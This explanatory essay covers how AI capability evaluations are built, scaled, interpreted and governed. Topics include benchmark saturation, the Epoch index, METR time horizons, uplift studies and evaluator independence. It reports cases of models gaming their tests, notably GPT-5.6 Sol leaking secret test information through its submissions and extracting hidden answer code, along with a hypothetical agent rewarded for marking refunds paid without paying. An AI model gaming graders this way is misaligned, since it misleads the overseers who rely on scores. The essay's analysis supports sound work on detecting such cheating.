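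Dong, Zhan and Hu ran four models three times each on 13 of the 18 Terminal-Bench tasks and printed the measured values that the pass/fail thresholds hide. The 156 runs cost about $115. Pass rates couldn't separate Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On a task about speeding up a financial calculation, all three passed every time, but Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, compared with 1.3 for the other two. The evidence that the measured values give a better overall ranking is weak, because they separated one more pair of models than the pass rates did, and that difference disappeared when the researchers compared only the runs that passed. The values did help to expose two runs in which the fourth model, GPT-5.3-Codex, had passed by cheating.

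Tied agents can also differ in cost. Four of the tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0 had known prices, and their median cost per run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. The cheapest of the four used the model with the highest price per token. The researchers advise reporting cost separately from quality, since a combined score may mostly reward low cost. On ALE-Bench, a score that combined the two tended to rank the later models in reverse order of their contest ratings.

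### Putting benchmarks on one scale

Researchers can also keep the old scores and connect them to scores on harder tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model ability. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and σ is the same S-shaped curve as in educational testing. When C equals D the score is 50 percent. The slope α depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty, and it is larger if they are all about equally hard.

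A small gain in capability raises the score by α·s(1 − s) times the gain, where s is the current score and α is the benchmark's slope. With a slope of 1, the multiplier is 0.25 at a score of 50 percent and 0.02 at 98 percent, so the same gain raises the score about thirteen times as much at 50 percent as at 98 percent. The invented example below has two benchmarks, each with a slope of 1.

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark (D = 0) | Score on the hard benchmark (D = 4) |
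|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 2 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 4 | 98% | 50% |
| D | 5 | 99% | 73% |

Models C and D are one unit apart, but only the hard benchmark separates them clearly.

Suppose model A has taken only the easy benchmark and model D only the hard one. We can compare them through model B, which has taken both. B scored 88 percent on the easy benchmark, which places it two units above that benchmark's difficulty, and 12 percent on the hard one, which places it two units below. The benchmarks are therefore four units apart, and A and D are five units apart.

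Ho and colleagues estimated every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, but they included only models with at least four scores. The units are arbitrary, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an easy test of common-sense language understanding, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The method reuses existing results, so it doesn't require new evaluations.

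The statistical model's main assumption is that one number can describe an AI model's ability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is false. It underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on SWE-bench Verified. On GeoBench, a test that uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A company that needs a programming agent should therefore look at programming scores before the overall index.

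Errors in the benchmarks carry over to the scale, because the formula counts points lost to wrong official answers as a limit to the model's ability. Some scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models. The newest benchmarks may look harder than they are, because most models score near zero on them, where the curve is flat and scores give little information about difficulty.

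It is also hard to say what one unit means in practice. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with METR's time horizons and found a close fit (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be perfect). By their conversion, a year's gain of 0.55 units multiplies the horizon by about 7.6, which is a doubling roughly every four months. The close fit is some evidence that the scale tracks more than benchmark scores, but time horizons also come from tests, and Fithian found that the time a task takes people isn't an even scale of difficulty for AI either.

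### METR's longer tasks

METR's January suite had too few tasks that the latest models failed, so for the November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. They also added more open-ended ones. They report that time horizons on METR's largely software-related tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold growth per year. METR's original rate of one doubling every seven months would give about 3.3-fold growth.

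A rough check also suggests fast growth. The best horizon rose from about an hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026, which is 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. The exact rate depends on the tasks, as the January revision showed, so forecasters shouldn't rely on the difference between 3.6 and 4.2 months. Uncertainty in the human times matters less for the rate. When ErnestScribbler included it, the horizons' confidence intervals widened by 14 percent, but the doubling rate barely changed.

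METR's tasks also cover work in which nobody can quickly check the answer. Newsroom America reports that the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, but did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The models also designed evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models are improving on work that is hard to score, but a time horizon measured on checkable tasks is weak evidence of how well they do it. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics. Developers have deliberately trained models in these fields, where a computer can easily reward a correct answer.

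### Why human baselines become costly

Human baselines take longer to collect as tasks get longer. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to 270, timing two people on each of fifty tasks of that length will take 27,000 hours, or more than 13 years of full-time work. A single 270-hour task takes a full-time employee nearly seven weeks, and at METR's current rate the horizon would grow by about a third in that time.

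Besides the cost, few experts can leave their jobs for weeks, and some who start will fail or give up. The evaluator can save money by estimating how long a task would take, but then the time horizon depends on the estimator's judgment. METR was already relying on estimates in January, when it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Harder tasks therefore help to separate models but make it less certain how their performance compares with a person's.

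### Studies of people using models

An uplift study can compare two models without including a group that works without AI. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that took eight hours with Opus 4.6, a speedup of 1.8. The task can still measure progress after participants beat any reference runtime, because they can keep making the script faster. But the study used only one task, and Fable 5's advantage could be much larger or smaller on another.

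Comparing how people perform with and without an agent measures how useful the agent is. Nadgir and colleagues ran a small randomised study in which people reproduced results from 20 machine-learning and social-science papers. They took less than half as long with an agent. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the sessions without an agent hit the three-hour limit before the person had finished.

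Researchers can also study work inside AI companies, where results matter most for judging how much AI is speeding up its own development. Anthropic gave METR access to confidential evidence for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The calculation uses Epoch's index, so it also depends on a unit representing the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as it does lower down.

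Readers can't fully check the conclusion because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR disclosed the removal and published its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which is a reason to treat the twofold estimate cautiously. Naam thinks Anthropic should publish more, as OpenAI has done with data on its internal use of AI.

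### When to revise or retire a benchmark

Akhtar and colleagues advise designers to set rules for revising, expanding or retiring a benchmark when they create it. This makes it harder for a developer to abandon a test just because its new model did badly. The right step depends on why the benchmark has stopped being useful.

| Finding | What to do |
|---|---|
| The leaders tie, but many tasks or graders are faulty | Repair them, regrade the saved runs and publish a new version |
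| The leaders tie well below the ceiling | Keep the benchmark; try more tasks or finer scores |
| The leaders tie near the ceiling on sound tasks | Stop ranking by accuracy; compare cost and reliability, or use the tasks to catch regressions |
| Models have trained on the answers | Stop using the scores as evidence of ability and write new tasks |
| A model passes a test meant to rule out a dangerous ability | Stop using the test for that purpose, even if it still separates other models |
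| The tasks no longer resemble the work the decision is about | Retire the benchmark, whatever the scores |

A single score can help identify benchmarks that may need review. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) combines how well a benchmark separates models, how much room is left for scores to rise, and how influential it is. Benchmarks widely regarded as saturated averaged 0.225, and those still in active use averaged 0.605. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, scored 0.22 and ranked 140th. The gap partly reflects how the groups were defined, because developers' use of a benchmark helps to determine both its influence and whether it counts as active. An influential benchmark with wrong answers in its answer key could also score well, so someone still has to inspect the tasks.

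Before retiring a benchmark, the evaluator should run several models on both the old and the new version. In the ALE-Bench study, Dong, Zhan and Hu linked the older half of the problems to the harder, newer half by rerunning three reference agents. The result was within 1 to 3 points of the accuracy they got by rerunning every old model. The evaluator should also keep the old tasks, grader, harness and transcripts under a dated version number, because developers may withdraw the models before anyone notices an error.

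Each problem in FrontierMath Tier 4 took a mathematician weeks to write, but the best score rose from 38 percent in early 2026 to 97.6 percent in September. An evaluator who depends on such a benchmark should commission new tasks while the best model still fails about half of the old ones, so that a replacement is under way before the top models tie.

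## The skills of evaluation work and of model training

Suppose an engineer at an airline trains its service agent, and within a month the agent's pass rate on simulated calls rises from 70 to 90 percent. The training has gone well if the agent also improves on calls it hasn't practised. A second engineer, who evaluates the agent, wants to know whether the simulated customers behave like real ones, whether the grader lets bad bookings through, and whether callers are any better off. This engineer may have done good work by showing that the 90 percent pass rate is very weak evidence that the agent serves callers well.

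| | Model training | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | A model that does better by a given signal, such as a reward | A justified claim about what the model can do or tends to do |
| Feedback | Frequent: the signal moves after each change | Slow or absent: a faulty evaluation still produces a number |
| Typical error | Raising the signal without improving the ability behind it | Measuring the wrong thing, or claiming more than the result supports |
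| Evidence of success | Better results on new tasks | Agreement with other tests, with experts and with real use |

Evaluation mistakes are hard to notice because they can raise scores. A failed training run often produces a worse score, while a grader that accepts empty replies makes the agent look good. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* describes evaluation as the discipline of building instruments that make behaviour observable and comparable over time. People who build these instruments have to check them against something other than the scores they produce.

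Microsoft Design's *The missing seat at the frontier team table* gives an example of a bad signal. A team optimised a conversational AI product for session length, assuming that engaged people stay longer. The numbers looked strong, but when researchers interviewed and watched users, they found that long sessions coincided with confusion. People kept rephrasing their questions and didn't know how to get out. The team switched to measuring whether users completed their tasks, and within two short development cycles repeated queries fell by nearly a third.

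The article doesn't describe a comparison group, so other changes to the product may have contributed to that fall. The first measure was flawed either way, because a change that confused people more could have counted as progress, and better training toward that measure would then have made the product worse. Microsoft Design also warns that teams often use the same behavioural data to train a system and to evaluate it, so the evaluation can't reveal problems in the data.

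### Yao's case for a different mindset

Shunyu Yao, one of the creators of τ-bench, argued in the 2025 essay *The Second Half* that evaluation was becoming more important than training. For decades, researchers had won recognition mainly by inventing training methods and model designs, and they used benchmarks to show that these worked. Yao thinks this period ended when the field found a general recipe, which is to train a model on a huge amount of text, scale it up, and use reinforcement learning on a model that can reason before it acts. A method designed for one task might then improve the score by 5 percent, while the next general model improves it by 30 percent without being designed for that task. Harder benchmarks only delay this, because the same recipe soon solves them too.

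Yet AI had beaten champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on exams without changing the economy very much. Yao calls this the utility problem and blames it partly on how evaluations are set up. In most, an agent works alone from the instruction to the result, whereas an employee asks questions along the way. Most also treat tasks as independent and average the scores. An engineer who fixes 500 faults in the same software gets to know it and works faster on the last ones, but an agent in a benchmark usually starts afresh on each one. Yao argues that researchers need to ask what is worth building and how to recognise real progress, which takes a mindset closer to a product manager's.

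The speed at which models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 fits the first part of this argument. The second part is a less complete description of the job. τ-bench included a simulated customer, which is the kind of realism Yao asks for, but an agent that returned empty responses still scored 38 percent on the airline tasks. A software tester would probably have thought to try such an agent, while a product manager might not have.

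Training isn't solved either. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. For such work, defining the signal is part of training, so the trainer needs some of an evaluator's skills. Yao's argument is better read as advice on how a researcher should spend the next year than as proof that the two jobs need different people.

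### An early list of skills

Apollo Research shared its starter guide with participants in a hackathon in November 2023, when few people did evaluation work full time. Much of the guide covers "LLM steering", its term for getting a language model to do specific things by prompting it, training it further or building software around it. The guide also recommends software engineering, a scientific mindset and a willingness to learn new techniques quickly. Apollo considers none of these skills required, and thinks newcomers can contribute early because the field needs less background knowledge than many others.

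The guide divides most projects into a conceptual part and an execution part. The conceptual part is deciding what to measure and which experiment would give strong evidence about it. Execution is writing the code, running the models, analysing the results and writing them up. Apollo thought that most progress at the time came from quick execution, because many simple questions were still open. But it thought the most important evidence might come from a few experiments that took weeks or months of thought, and it expected evaluators to specialise as the field matured.

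This advice comes from the experience of people who do the work. Apollo writes "in our experience", and Anthropic and Microsoft Design also describe what their own teams found useful. None of them compared evaluations by people with a particular skill to evaluations by people without it. Their advice is plausible because it matches the faults that audits have found, but it can't show which skill matters most or how much training in it would help.

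### Framing a claim and designing an experiment

In its September summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) said it wanted to assess whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. Tests of the finished model mainly help assess the first claim. The second is about the effect of earlier tools inside the company, so assessing it also requires information from Anthropic.

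METR also stated that it did not try to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies, or whether the model had particular alignment properties. This matters because a reader who learns only that an outside group tested the model before release might take that as a general assurance of safety. METR's capability tests consisted of five tasks run over ten business days, which would be weak support for such an assurance.

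METR's pilot study shows why experimental design is a skill of its own. METR randomly assigned models to researchers and gave them all the same task, speeding up a script. This design addresses two problems with simply asking researchers which model they use and how productive they are: the best researchers may be the first to adopt a new model, and people with easy projects may seem to benefit most from it.

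The designers also had to choose how to measure time. They limited participants to eight hours of active human time, which suits a company that wants to save its researchers' labour. A company with a deadline cares more about elapsed time, including any hours when people are only waiting for an agent or a script to finish. The same two models could have a different speedup by that measure, so a report that gave only "1.8 times as fast" would leave readers guessing which measure it used.

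### Statistics and subject knowledge

Software can calculate a standard error, so the harder statistical skill is noticing what a calculation assumes. Fithian estimated time horizons without assuming that human time is an even scale of difficulty, then compared them with METR's by cross-validation, which tests how well a model predicts results left out when it was fitted. Fithian's estimates did better. Fithian recommends publishing diagnostic plots next to time horizons so that readers can see where the scale is uneven.

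ErnestScribbler questioned a different assumption in the same data, that the average of the successful human times is known precisely. Both reanalyses needed METR's data and someone willing to doubt a number that looked settled. ErnestScribbler also asked METR for more data.

In another of Microsoft Design's examples, an AI agent warns staff about problems with sales orders, and its evaluators assumed that each problem affects one order. User researchers found that staff normally handle several linked orders, where one approval sets off others. The agent could therefore pass every test even though none covered the trade-offs that make the job difficult, and no statistical check would have found this fault. Microsoft Design asks readers to imagine this agent, so the example may be an illustration rather than a record of a real project.

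Qodo, which makes code review software, had a similar problem. According to Anthropic, Qodo was initially unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-step coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer, more complex work. Qodo then built tests in which the model acts as an agent. Anthropic sells the model, so this explanation serves its interests, but single-step tests are a limited measure of performance on longer work.

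### Reading what the model did

In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its suite of software tasks and detected more cheating than with any other public model it had run on the same agent harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

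Finding runs in which a model cheated takes software skills as well as careful reading. The evaluator has to know what a normal submission looks like, notice when one differs, and work out how it got past the protections. The evaluator must then decide how to count these runs, for example when a model passes 60 of 100 tasks but cheated on 15 of those 60.

| Treatment of the 15 runs | Calculation | Score |
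|---|---|---|
| Count them as passes | 60/100 | 60% |
| Count them as failures | 45/100 | 45% |
| Leave those tasks out | 45/85 | 53% |

Counting the 15 tasks on which the model cheated as failures gives the share of tasks that it solved as intended. This may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of them honestly if it had tried. Leaving them out avoids assuming that the model would have failed them, but it treats the remaining 85 tasks as typical, although models may cheat more often on hard tasks. Counting them as passes measures how often the model gets past the grader, which is rarely what people want to know. METR acknowledged that its time horizon for Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. It also believes that the prompts in the harness can influence how often a model cheats.

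Anthropic built tools for viewing transcripts and calls reading them a critical skill for developing agents. As a rule, it does not take a score at face value until somebody has examined the evaluation and read some transcripts. People who train models have just as much reason to read them, because reinforcement learning rewards any behavior that passes the grader. If the airline's agent earns a reward for marking refunds as paid without sending the money, more training will make it do so more often.

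### Reporting a result that fell short

METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR reported that it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but this conclusion rested partly on background knowledge of earlier models and a small amount of information from Anthropic.

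METR separated what the tests showed from what it believed on other grounds, so a reader who distrusts the information from Anthropic knows which conclusion to discount. If METR had reported only the pass rate, readers could have assumed that the failed tasks marked the model's limit. Reporting results this clearly depends on the other skills, because an evaluator who hasn't defined the claim beforehand may not notice that the test didn't settle it.

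### Who does which part

Few people have all of these skills, but a team can divide the work. Anthropic tried several arrangements and found that it worked best for a dedicated evaluation team to own the core infrastructure while subject experts and product teams contribute most of the tasks and run the evaluations themselves. It encourages product managers, customer service staff and salespeople to write tasks with the help of its programming agent. An airline could divide the work on Tom's refund in the same way. A service manager knows that Tom should be told about travel credit, and the evaluation team knows how to give each trial a fresh database and check that the grader rejects an agent that says nothing.

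Under this arrangement, a product team writes tests that it also wants to pass, so it may unintentionally leave out calls that its agent handles badly. The central team can limit this by drawing some tasks at random from call records and withholding them from the product team.

Shared software makes the split easier. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, Ghosh, ariG23498 and colleagues (2026) argue that existing open-source tasks, environments and tools let builders spend their effort on domain expertise and validation. They publish on the site of Hugging Face, whose business is sharing models and data, but they make a good point that outsiders can hardly check or extend an evaluation whose methods, code and data are private.

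Apollo Research describes two evaluation jobs in its guide. An evaluation engineer builds tools for testing models, manages data and computing resources, plots results and knows the basics of experimental design. Apollo considers steering models the engineer's core skill. A research scientist needs most of the same engineering skills, but spends more time deciding which experiments matter and explaining the findings to colleagues, outsiders and sometimes regulators. Apollo thinks research scientists do more hands-on work in evaluation than in other fields.

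The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice similarly asks developers who sign it to use evaluation teams that combine technical expertise in model evaluation with knowledge of the risk in question. A team that tests for help with biological weapons should therefore also include people who understand biology. The code also asks for enough computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that the team can find software bugs and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is. It generally expects developers to bring in qualified independent evaluators too, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified.

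The combination is sensible, but the code can't guarantee that the two kinds of expert work together. If the biologists write their questions in the first week and never see a transcript, the team may not notice that the model misread an abbreviation.

### Where the two jobs overlap

The jobs of training and evaluating models overlap. Because an attacker may retrain a model, Apollo Research advises evaluators to learn fine-tuning, including how to run it on many chips and choose settings such as the learning rate. For agents, it considers reinforcement learning preferable in some cases. Training is part of any evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous ability, because an evaluator who can't use either method may report that a model lacks the ability when it has only learned to refuse.

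The two jobs also use the same tools. A simulated airline with a database and a grader can test an agent, and it can also train one if the developer turns the grader's result into a reward. Anthropic lists giving researchers metrics to optimise against as one of the benefits of evaluations. Someone who has built training environments will already know how agents exploit graders, so evaluation teams have good reason to hire people with reinforcement learning experience.

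However, a task can't serve both purposes. Suppose the airline has 400 tasks and trains its agent on 300 of them. The score on those 300 shows how well the agent has learned them, and only the other 100 can show whether it handles new calls. If the trainer then tries 20 versions of the agent and keeps the one that does best on the 100, that score will also be too high on average, because the winner was probably lucky as well as good. The evaluator therefore needs a third set of tasks that nobody looks at until the choice is final. Careful trainers know this as well as evaluators do, but a trainer has a reason to look at the third set early, and the evaluator is there to prevent that.

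Yao's essay and Apollo's guide are therefore compatible. Yao's essay is mainly about choosing what to measure, where knowing how people work helps more than experience of training models. Apollo's guide is about bringing out what a model can do, and training experience helps a great deal with that. A developer hiring for a dangerous-capability team should give more weight to skill in bringing out capabilities, which an airline choosing a service agent can usually do without.

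### Skill and independence

A skilled evaluator can still have an incentive to favor a particular conclusion. A developer's staff know the model best and may have access to its training data, but their employer earns money by releasing the model. An outside group has less at stake, but it depends on the developer for access. METR publishes the terms of its work, which differ from case to case.

| METR's assessment | Agreement | The developer's influence on the text |
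|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard non-disclosure agreement | OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 | Unpaid agreement | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final version |
| AI research at Anthropic in October 2026 | Access to confidential evidence | Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |

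OpenAI's approval evidently didn't remove everything unfavourable, since the post about Sol reports the record rate of cheating. But readers can't tell whether the review softened any of the wording. In its summary for Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) lists Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher among its main reasons for calling the model a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Supplying part of the evidence gave Anthropic more influence than editing alone would.

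The October assessment handled the problem better than a silent cut would have. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on removed information, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Some removals were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers still have to trust METR's judgment about the missing evidence, but they know where they are relying on it.

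Skill and independence can't substitute for each other. An excellent statistician can't correct for evidence that the developer never handed over, and an outsider with no stake in the result can still use a grader that accepts empty replies. Someone commissioning an evaluation should therefore ask about each separately. To judge skill, they should ask what the evaluators have built before and which errors they found in it. To judge independence, they should ask who pays the evaluators, who controls their access and who can change the report.

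### Evaluations designed by models

If AI models could design good evaluations, the shortage of skilled people would matter less. In the November 2026 test by Kinniment and colleagues, METR's staff found none of the models' designs useful. But Newsroom America also reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 had reached "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

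Both statements can be true if a design could meet the bar without being useful to METR. Newsroom America's summary, which is based on articles about MIT Technology Review's coverage, leaves out how METR defined the bar and gives no figure for designs by people. If METR's staff would reject nine out of ten proposals from their own colleagues, a few rejected proposals from a model would mean much less. The result is therefore decent evidence that models weren't yet replacing METR's designers, but weak evidence of how far behind they were.

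Models do much better when somebody else has defined success. METR based its favourable view of Mythos 5.2 primarily on information from Anthropic and on the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each change to the program in that contest is judged by whether it saves time. But when METR gave Mythos 5 a more open-ended research task, it saw the model make poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise, both of which evaluators have to decide every day.

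This pattern supports the distinction between improving a signal and choosing one, although training involves both, since deciding what a model should learn next is also open-ended. The rating of evaluation designs had also improved within a year, so the gap may not last. Matt Putz, one of the report's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, according to Newsroom America.

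Models already carry out much of the work. ErnestScribbler reports that AI wrote practically all the code for the reanalysis of METR's data, that the ideas were a joint effort, and that a human wrote all of the post's text. An airline could divide the work similarly, with a model writing the program that resets the database and a service manager deciding which calls are worth testing.
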